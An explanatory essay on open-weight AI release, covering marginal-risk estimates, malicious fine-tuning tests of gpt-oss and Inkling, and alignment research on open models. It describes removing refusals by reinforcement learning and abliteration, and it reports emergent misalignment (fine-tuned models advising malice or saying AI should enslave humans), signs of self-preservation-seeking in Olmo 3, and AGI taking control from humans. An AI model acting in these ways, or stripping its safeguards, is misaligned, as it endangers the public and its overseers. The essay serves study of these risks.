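The new model leads to 40 more successful intrusions a year, which cost $20 million, and defenders use it to avert $12 million of harm, so the release adds $8 million of harm a year. If defenders averted $25 million instead, the release would reduce the harm from intrusions. If they averted $12 million but the release also attracted 500 additional attempts, there would be 70 more successful intrusions a year instead of 40, and the added harm would nearly triple, to $23 million.

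None of this affects the total much, because biological attacks account for almost all of it. The model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by only about one percentage point, but the harm per success is so large that this adds $10 billion a year in expected harm. The numbers behind that figure are the hardest to estimate. If the rise in the success rate were a tenth as large, the figure would fall by $9 billion.

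The argument from timing is more convincing for some developers than for others. If a model is weaker in every relevant way than existing open models, releasing it adds no marginal risk. A developer at the frontier might estimate the wait for an equal open model at three to eight months, the recent lag of open models behind closed ones. But the release itself may shorten that wait, since it can put pressure on competitors to publish and gives them a model to learn from. The months also matter more if defenders would have used them to repair their systems.

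### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, its researchers ran a malicious fine-tuning test on the larger model, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not have built such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

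They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Here, the model scored well by complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to answer difficult questions with a web browser. They used public and internal sets of biology questions, including some on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used o3, OpenAI's closed model, to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

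For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a file to retrieve hidden text. They gave the model a browser and the usual hacking tools, but blocked websites that contained the solutions.

They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they also compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

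| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
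| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Varies | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, so the refusals had hidden the model's ability to answer. The model scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

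The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is best treated as a tie. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version, puts o3 ahead on that test, and Zhang gives the difference as 1.2 points.

Fine-tuning made little difference to the cyber results, because the original model had never refused the challenges, leaving no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The fine-tuned version scored 3 points below o3 on the professional challenges, according to the model card. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too early. Later models are much better at long tasks, so this result is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

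Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but did not substantially advance the frontier. They also concluded that it was below the High level in both fields. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models would exaggerate gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss, their own model, and given it a browser but tested the others mostly as released. When they compared the models on more equal terms, using the original gpt-oss without a browser, they found that on most of the biology tests at least one other open model scored about as well.

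The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of low marginal risk. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Attackers had no access to that version, so a model could score below it and still offer them something new. The comparison mainly helps show that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High level.

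The researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They had few training examples for some skills, used fairly simple software to direct the model, and did not try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The filtering seems to have had little effect, though, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way.

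OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. METR (2025) explained that it reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the High level, but did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

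The outcome also depended on when OpenAI ran the comparison. At first, the main open competitor to gpt-oss was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss. The same model would have added more risk if OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach for relying on a baseline that changes as other models come out, and on a framework that OpenAI wrote for itself.

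### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. The company seems to decide case by case whether to release weights, so its later models may not be open, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 31, 2026) describes how the company assessed Inkling and a smaller version. The company's own tests measured what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could apply that knowledge, how they responded to a wide range of harmful requests, and whether they could tell harmful prompts from similar harmless ones in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three areas, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

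Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive its users or sabotage their work.

Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst that its models could be made to do. According to the model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, the company tested versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what they could do without safeguards. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

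This is close to OpenAI's reasoning, but Thinking Machines also wrote that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model can match its rivals on every test and still make misuse easier because it is cheaper to run, simpler to customise, or able to accept images and sound. Such a model could raise the number of attempts in the equation even if the best attacker's chance of success stayed the same. Wallace and colleagues listed a similar limitation of their own study, which compared models only by test scores and not by how easy they were to fine-tune or how often they made things up.

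Inkling's risk was easier to estimate than a frontier model's would be, because its developer could compare it with stronger models already in circulation. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but acknowledges that risks are better understood behind the frontier than at it. When a model can do something no earlier model could, no existing model's record of misuse would help predict what will happen.

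### Small increases can add up

The main objection to judging releases this way is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers succeed at some harmful task 2% of the time, and that developers may publish any model that raises this rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the best open model available. If six releases in a row each add 3 points, every release complies with the rule, but attackers end up succeeding 20% of the time. The total increase of 18 points is more than three times the limit for a single release.

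A series of open releases could reach a high level of risk without any single large step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. According to the report, a marginal comparison needs a stable limit on tolerable risk, set beforehand. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk for the same reason.

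There is some evidence that the danger is growing in this way. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk score for any model rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry. These scores come from tests of both open and closed models, so they do not measure how much harm open releases have caused. But they suggest that the best existing alternative, against which developers judge each new release, can become considerably more dangerous within a year.

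One reply is that the comparison still describes the developer's choice correctly. The developer cannot undo the earlier releases, so by the sixth release attackers already have a model that gives them a 17% chance of success, and withholding the new one would prevent only a further 3-point increase. This is true of a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total 18-point increase.

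The reply also assumes that competitors' behaviour makes a developer's caution pointless, which is not always true. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a model. If one company weakens its safeguards because a rival has, total harm can increase. Standards could also fall suddenly if one company's decision led many others to relax their safeguards at once.

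Developers could show how risk accumulates across releases by comparing each new model with two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use, and recommends that developers state which one. In the example, the developer of the sixth model would report that it adds 3 points to existing open models and 18 points to what attackers could do at the start. Readers would see the total, but reporting it would not stop the release.

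A fixed capability limit could catch increases that add up over several releases. If developers measured the 5 points from the original 2%, the first release would pass and the second would fail, because it brings the total increase to 6 points. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models and also applied a fixed limit, by checking whether the model reached the High level. Tse and colleagues propose suspending or postponing any open release that crosses certain "red lines" in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, regardless of how it compares with other models. They would set lower limits for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot add safeguards later. They also advise developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed the acceptable level of risk.

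The difficulty is getting all developers to respect the same limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one allows "risk creep". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly. Without one, a developer that stops at the limit may see a competitor publish a similar model soon afterwards. The first developer's restraint would still delay the harm, which could help a good deal if defenders used the time.

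A fixed limit may also need to change as defences improve. Tse and colleagues argue that a model too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable later if society had become better at preventing or surviving the attacks. In the example, attackers who succeed 20% of the time might do less harm than they originally did at 2% if a successful attack had become much easier to contain. But the developer would need evidence that defences had improved this much.

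### Expected deaths from biological misuse

Anyone who sets a fixed limit for biology needs some idea of the total harm that crossing it would cause. An AI safety researcher offered an estimate in mid-2025, writing for readers interested in effective altruism. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. The researcher estimated that publishing the weights of models that did have this ability would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year, though this figure is very uncertain.

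The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected value. Most years would bring few deaths or none, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions. The researcher modeled such a pandemic on Covid-19, with about 30 million deaths, and thought that open weights would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than Covid-19.

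The estimate depends most on how many moderately competent people want to carry out a biological attack, which nobody knows. The researcher also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to do. One reader calculated that epidemics since 1900 have killed an average of about 2.4 million people a year, scaled to today's population, so 100,000 more deaths would be an increase of about 4%.

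The randomised trial with laboratory novices gives some reason to doubt that models from mid-2025 had reached this level, but it was too small to be conclusive. Some of the stronger open models released since then may have reached it.

The estimate also uses a different baseline from the ones OpenAI and Thinking Machines used. It compares a world where such models are openly available with one where none are and closed models have strong safeguards. The 100,000 deaths therefore come from the whole class of models, not from a single release. The first release in the class would add most of them, and a later, equally capable one would add few. Each later developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the expected deaths continued every year, which is the accumulation problem again.

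The researcher valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. But the researcher still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce a larger danger. The researcher saw a roughly 30% chance that people would lose control of much more powerful AI systems. Open weights could lower that risk by letting people outside the AI companies do safety research and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

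The researcher would not campaign for these releases, because they would probably lead to deaths, but thought that people chiefly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against them either. The researcher thought developers who went ahead should at least test their models properly, filter virology out of the training data, and press for better checks by companies that make DNA to order. Strict screening of customers and orders could, in the researcher's view, remove most of the risk from amateurs, but it would do less against models that could help design new weapons.

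The researcher expected the risks of release to outweigh the benefits once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that greatly accelerated research on biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous to release. Before that point, much of the case for release rests on how useful open weights are to safety research. The researcher thought they would be much less useful if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

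## What does alignment research gain from models aligned by different methods?

Much of the argument for releasing aligned chat models is about research. No developer has shown that its alignment method is reliable, and methods that do about equally well on today's models might fail in different ways on stronger ones. To compare the methods, researchers need models trained with each of them, but most cannot afford to train a large chat model even once. If developers release the models they have already trained, many more people can study which methods work.

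Alignment diversity here means variety in alignment methods. The argument would be much weaker if developers turned out to train their models in nearly the same way, or if researchers could learn as much from a base model, a published recipe or an interface.

### Two early statements of the argument

EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, made an early version of this argument when it published a base model with 20 billion weights. Black, Biderman and colleagues wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that open access to large language models was critical to safety research. The companies that owned such models employed far fewer people on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. Outsiders could do only limited research on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for access and kept the training data private. EleutherAI also published a partly trained copy of its model for every 1,000 steps of training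 so that others could study how its abilities developed.

The paper gives a good example of why studying one model is not enough. An earlier study, which examined only GPT-3, found that worked examples did not improve the model's answers on a test of academic knowledge. When Black and colleagues gave five examples to GPT-NeoX-20B and another family of open models, both improved substantially.

GPT-NeoX-20B had no refusals to study or remove, so this was an argument for open weights in general. Black and colleagues also expected the release to do little for capabilities research because the leading companies already had stronger models, a reason that the developer of a frontier model could not give.

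The volunteer project OpenAssistant applied the argument to alignment. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) objected that a few laboratories held nearly all the human feedback needed to train assistants, which limited the diversity of alignment research. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and the project published this data along with several chat models and reward models. The project told volunteers to point out the dangers of risky activities and discourage illegal ones, whereas most companies' policies were to refuse whole categories of request.

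OpenAssistant added a new source of preferences, but its volunteers were not representative of people in general. Of the annotators, 89% identified as male, their median age was 26, and a small number of very active people supplied much of the data. OpenAssistant is also only partly a precedent for publishing finished chat models, because its main contribution was the data, which anyone could use to align their own model.

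### How the main methods differ

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers but gives it few examples of what to avoid.

Preference training also uses the answers that raters rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version that uses a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, adjusts the chat model directly, without a reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), DPO had become the dominant method by 2024.

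Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces most of the human judgements about harm with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and an AI rater then uses the principles to choose the better answer from each pair. The developer can read and debate the principles, but the results depend on how the AI rater interprets them.

In 2024, OpenAI described a more detailed version called rule-based rewards. Developers write short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it apologises briefly or that it lectures the user. A language model checks each statement, and the results contribute to the reward. Developers can change the refusal policy by rewriting the rules instead of collecting new comparisons.

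Other researchers start earlier, while the base model is still learning to predict text. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues labelled passages of the training text as acceptable or unacceptable, so that the finished model could be prompted to produce only the acceptable kind. Developers can also leave harmful text out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from recent studies that removing a whole field of science can give a model lasting protection against tampering, but that removing toxic text, or text related to refusing harmful requests, does not seem to.

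Developers usually combine several of these methods. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, safety fine-tuning takes few resources to undo, whichever method the developer used. Researchers have mostly gained a better understanding of how alignment works and where it goes wrong.

### What researchers have learned from published models

Models aligned by different methods can help researchers test whether a finding depends on the method. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single pattern of internal activity, which appeared in all 13 chat models they studied. Six of the models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples and seven through preference training, so the pattern was probably not a quirk of one method. The researchers needed the weights both to find the pattern and to suppress it.

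Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Some came from the Instruct version, which answers directly, and others from the Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both versions start from the same base model and go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each checkpoint two public sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each final answer was unsafe.

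| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Finished model | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the safety improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO then made both versions less safe, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as it had after supervised fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the finished model would see an improvement over the base model and miss the decline after supervised fine-tuning.

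The Think version was less safe than Instruct at every stage compared. Reasoning may not have caused the difference, because Ai2 also trained the two versions on different data and towards different objectives. Latif and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba in which users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points in all four sizes they tested. The smallest increase, in the largest model, could have been due to chance.

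Another study of Olmo 3 found a similar rise and fall in a different behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 76 tasks to look for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue goals such as power or self-preservation because they help with almost any other goal. The model showed such signs in 19 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, 29 after DPO and 35 early in reinforcement learning, but only nine at the end. The rise after DPO could be chance, since the model began showing signs in 18 tasks and stopped in eight. The drop from the supervised stage to the end of training is harder to explain by chance, because the model stopped showing signs in 13 tasks and began in three.

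The weaker safety in the two studies might come from DPO itself or from Ai2's preference data, since both studies used models from Ai2. To tell which, researchers would need to examine the same stages of a model whose developer used DPO with different data.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives some reason to suspect the data. Xiao and Aranguri found that adding a harmless formatting instruction to a harmful request sometimes made OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, comply. The model almost always refused these requests before DPO but complied about 7% of the time afterward. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they present harmful requests on their own.

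To find the cause, the researchers compared patterns of activity inside the earlier copy. They took 150 requests that produced the bad behaviour and ran two replies to each through the model, the original refusal and the later harmful answer. Subtracting the average activity for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer gave a list of numbers, a vector, representing the change in behaviour. They averaged these vectors over all the requests. They also made a vector for each of the 378,341 preference pairs in the training data, this time subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one:

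score of a pair = cosine similarity (change in behaviour, preferred answer − rejected answer)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high score therefore suggests that training on the pair pushed the model towards the bad behaviour. Many of the suspect pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as preferred and a refusal as rejected. These errors arose by accident when Ai2 used GPT-4o to grade answers from 20 language models, and GPT-4o sometimes gave the wrong answer the higher grade.

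Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model to check that these pairs caused the harmful answers. Removing 30,000 of the highest-scoring pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping their labels reduced it to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, so other developers could afford to check their own data this way.

This is probably the clearest example of outside researchers finding an alignment failure, explaining it and showing how to fix it. Besides the finished weights, they needed the preference data, the training code and the copy of the model from before DPO. They chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model family that came with all of these.

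Researchers cannot always explain what they find, even when they have copies of a model from several stages of training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits across the publicly available versions of Ai2's Tülu 3 models from after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The habits began in supervised fine-tuning. Later stages strengthened some and weakened others but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken.

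### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code changed its behaviour in conversations unrelated to code. The model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and open models have let them test how general it is.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure and secure fine-tuning in 12 open models, usually with two runs from different random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned in both runs. Three models did so in only one run, and the other seven, including both sizes of gpt-oss, showed no consistent effect. A researcher with access only to DeepSeek-V3.1 might have thought the problem was universal, and one with access only to gpt-oss might have missed it.

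The same comparison included some base models alongside their chat versions. DeepSeek's chat model was affected more consistently than its base model, but for Qwen3-30B only the base model showed an effect, in one run. Earlier alignment training therefore does not seem to protect a model reliably, although two runs per model are too few to conclude much more.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with several fine-tuning datasets. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of misaligned answers barely changed, rising from 13.5% to 13.7%, and Gemma 4 31B was also fairly resistant. These were the two newest models, but among the other six, newer ones were not consistently more resistant. All eight became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some answers that looked misaligned may have resulted from the model becoming worse at answering.

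These comparisons identify models worth studying but do not show why those models are resistant. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ in size, design, training data and alignment, any of which could matter. A controlled comparison applies different methods to the same model. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, running each method five times and using a larger Qwen model to score the results. The average alignment score was 85 with no protective method, 87 with constitutional AI and 91 with the paper's proposed method. The gap between constitutional AI and no protection was about as large as the variation between runs. The study is also small, and its designers had their own method to promote.

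Access to weights also lets researchers look for warning signs before any harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal activity of base and chat models as they processed test questions. This activity helped predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers from a fine-tuned copy. If the result holds for other models, a developer might be able to estimate how misaligned a model would become after narrow fine-tuning before offering it to customers.

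### Which research needs the aligned weights

Several of these studies could have been done without publicly released chat model weights. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service. The comparison of Qwen3 with and without reasoning could have been run through an interface that let users turn reasoning on or off and showed the answers.

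Other projects depend more on training recipes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) examines whether outsiders can tell that a model trained on a particular text. Its researchers reran OLMo 2's post-training with Ai2's own scripts, changing the code only to save intermediate copies of the model and correct a folder name. *WildTrace* (2026) studies a similar problem using Olmo 3's base model, intermediate copies and training data.

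| Question | Least access that would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give unsafe answers? | An interface | Latif and colleagues, Qwen3 comparison |
| Does narrow fine-tuning make it misaligned? | A fine-tuning service | Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o |
| What happens inside when it refuses? | The aligned weights | Arditi and colleagues |
| At which stage did a behaviour appear? | Copies from each stage | Latif and colleagues, Olmo 3 |
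| Which training examples caused it? | An earlier copy, the data and the recipe | Xiao and Aranguri |
| What changes if a developer aligns the same base model differently? | The base model, the data and a recipe | Ai2's Olmo 3 release |

Researchers most need the finished weights when they want to study the internals of a widely used model or train it further in ways its developer would not allow. Access to weights matters more for large models, which outsiders cannot recreate from a training recipe. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. They also argue that a science of managing the risks of open models needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

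Researchers may need the weights without everyone else needing them too, so some other form of access might preserve much of the benefit.

### How different the published methods are

Researchers have fewer alignment methods to study than the number of open models suggests. The 12 models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* came from only four developers, and models from one developer often share much of their post-training. Developers now also commonly follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training and reinforcement learning, though they differ in the details.

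The data overlaps as well. In 2023 Kilcher and colleagues noted that most openly available instruction data came from other language models. Alpaca, for example, was trained on answers generated by one of OpenAI's models. Other models also generated the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, and GPT-4o graded them. Two developers who use GPT-4o as a grader may give their models some of the same blind spots, even if one uses DPO and the other a reward model. If the same failure then appeared in both models, researchers could mistake a fault in the grader for a general fact about alignment.

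Open-weight models still vary in how they were aligned. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about written safety policies before answering, an approach it calls deliberative alignment, and released the weights. Neither gpt-oss model showed consistent emergent misalignment. The method may have contributed, but there are too many other differences between gpt-oss and other models to credit it. Constitutional AI is less well represented because Anthropic, which developed it, has not released the weights of its Claude models. Releasing a Claude model would therefore add more variety of method than releasing another model trained on a rival's answers, especially if Anthropic also explained how it trained the model.

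### Whether the research also speeds up capabilities

Alignment and capability are hard to separate, because many of the same techniques make a model both safer and more useful. Kilcher and colleagues credited alignment training with making chat models much easier to use and contributing to their rapid adoption. Better methods for training a model towards a chosen goal can also help developers who care little about safety.

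In 2024, for example, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, to improve a model's mathematics. Publishing the technique helped both Ai2, whose published scripts for OLMo 2 use it, and Latif and colleagues, who used it as one of their methods for making a reasoning model safer.

Black and colleagues acknowledged that their release might speed up capabilities research. They expected the effect to be small because the most important discovery, that larger models worked better, was already public, and because most of the benefit would go to people with less money and computing power. This reasoning still makes sense for a developer well behind the frontier. But even if the leaders learn nothing from a release, it can help other followers catch up, shortening the months in which defenders have access to stronger models than attackers do.

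Safety research can also help attackers directly, as abliteration shows. Keeping the study by Arditi and colleagues private might have slowed the technique's spread, but attackers could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning, and developers would have known less about how fragile those safeguards were.

### Lowering one risk while raising another

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a more basic conflict, which is that better alignment could reduce the danger from an AI system while increasing the danger from the people who use it. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical future AI far better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. If an AGI's goals differ from those its designers intended, it might seek power and take control from humans. If it reliably does what its users want, some of them could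 have it do terrible things.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment conflicts with preventing misuse in practice, because current techniques make models easier to direct towards whatever goal the trainer chooses. The idea of alignment doesn't itself create this conflict, since a system aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would not help one group dominate the rest. The researchers who developed constitutional AI had already acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. A helpful model with its refusals removed can be very useful to a criminal, who would get little use from one that ignores instructions.

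Publishing only base models would probably do little to reduce misuse by skilled attackers, since Alpaca showed that people could turn a base model into an assistant for a few hundred dollars. It could do more to reduce misuse by people who lack the skill to do this, as long as nobody else posts an assistant built on the same base.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that publishing weights affects the risks of both misuse and misalignment. More people can misuse the model, and nobody can ensure that all the copies stay aligned. But independent and poorly funded researchers can do more alignment work. Wider access also makes it less likely that a few people will control all the most powerful AI, and such control could also lead to catastrophic misuse. They conclude only that the two risks would probably trade off in some realistic situations. They do not estimate the size of either effect,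 and their argument is mostly about systems that do not yet exist.

They are more confident about measures that could lower both risks, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring independent assessments before release. Better funding for alignment research may not lower both, because the resulting techniques could also make models easier to misuse.

For current models, the conflict is milder when researchers can learn what they need from small ones. Latif and colleagues used Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights, and Xiao and Aranguri did most of their work on an OLMo 2 model of the same size. Models this small add little to what attackers can already do. The research case for publishing a frontier model is stronger if important failures appear only in large models, but the evidence is mixed. The two models with consistent emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*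 had 671 billion and 235 billion weights, but gpt-oss-120b showed no more of it than much smaller models did. Xiao and Aranguri found the same weakness in the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, so the smaller model would have been enough to find it.

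## Is it better for users and for safety if models hold different values and limits?

Variety in alignment methods mainly helps researchers, but two other arguments for publishing weights concern how the finished models behave. The first is that no single developer should decide what everyone's assistant says and refuses. The second is that models aligned in similar ways may make the same errors, so people who use one to check another would miss them.

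### Who should choose an assistant's values

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford gave four reasons for publishing chat models without refusals. The first was that every group, including Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims, deserved a model of its own. Most open chat models at the time had learned from answers written by ChatGPT, so they had picked up values chosen by OpenAI, which he described as those of American popular culture with a progressive lean. He also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and that software on his own computer should do what he asks. Finally, he wrote that people who want to add their own values need a model that doesn't already have someone else's.

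These reasons don't all support the same kind of model. The cultural argument supports models with other values, possibly stricter ones, since a religious group might want an assistant that declines more requests than ChatGPT does. The ownership argument supports removing every refusal. Hartford accepted that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he held users responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. That comparison is easier to accept for the small models he altered in 2023 than for a model that can write a browser exploit.

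Hartford removed refusals and what he considered biased answers from the training data in the same pass. One reader asked how he could recognise a biased answer, and whether he was replacing one bias with another. The question is fair, because choosing which answers to delete is also a value judgement.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, make a more careful case for models that can represent many values. They argue that standard preference training fits a model to the average rater and treats disagreement as noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports assisted dying and 40% prefer one that opposes it. A reward model trained on their choices scores the first answer higher, and the chat model may then learn to give that answer nearly every time.

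Reward models seem to handle disagreement badly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores tracked the human average less closely where raters disagreed and where people thought the answers were about equally good.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could do better:

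- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.)
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks it to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

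Asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the main positions. A steerable one could argue as a shopkeeper or a cyclist might. If 55% of residents supported the ban, a distributional one would support it in about 55% of its replies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this last condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

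where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it. Researchers have to estimate that share from surveys, so the target is itself uncertain.

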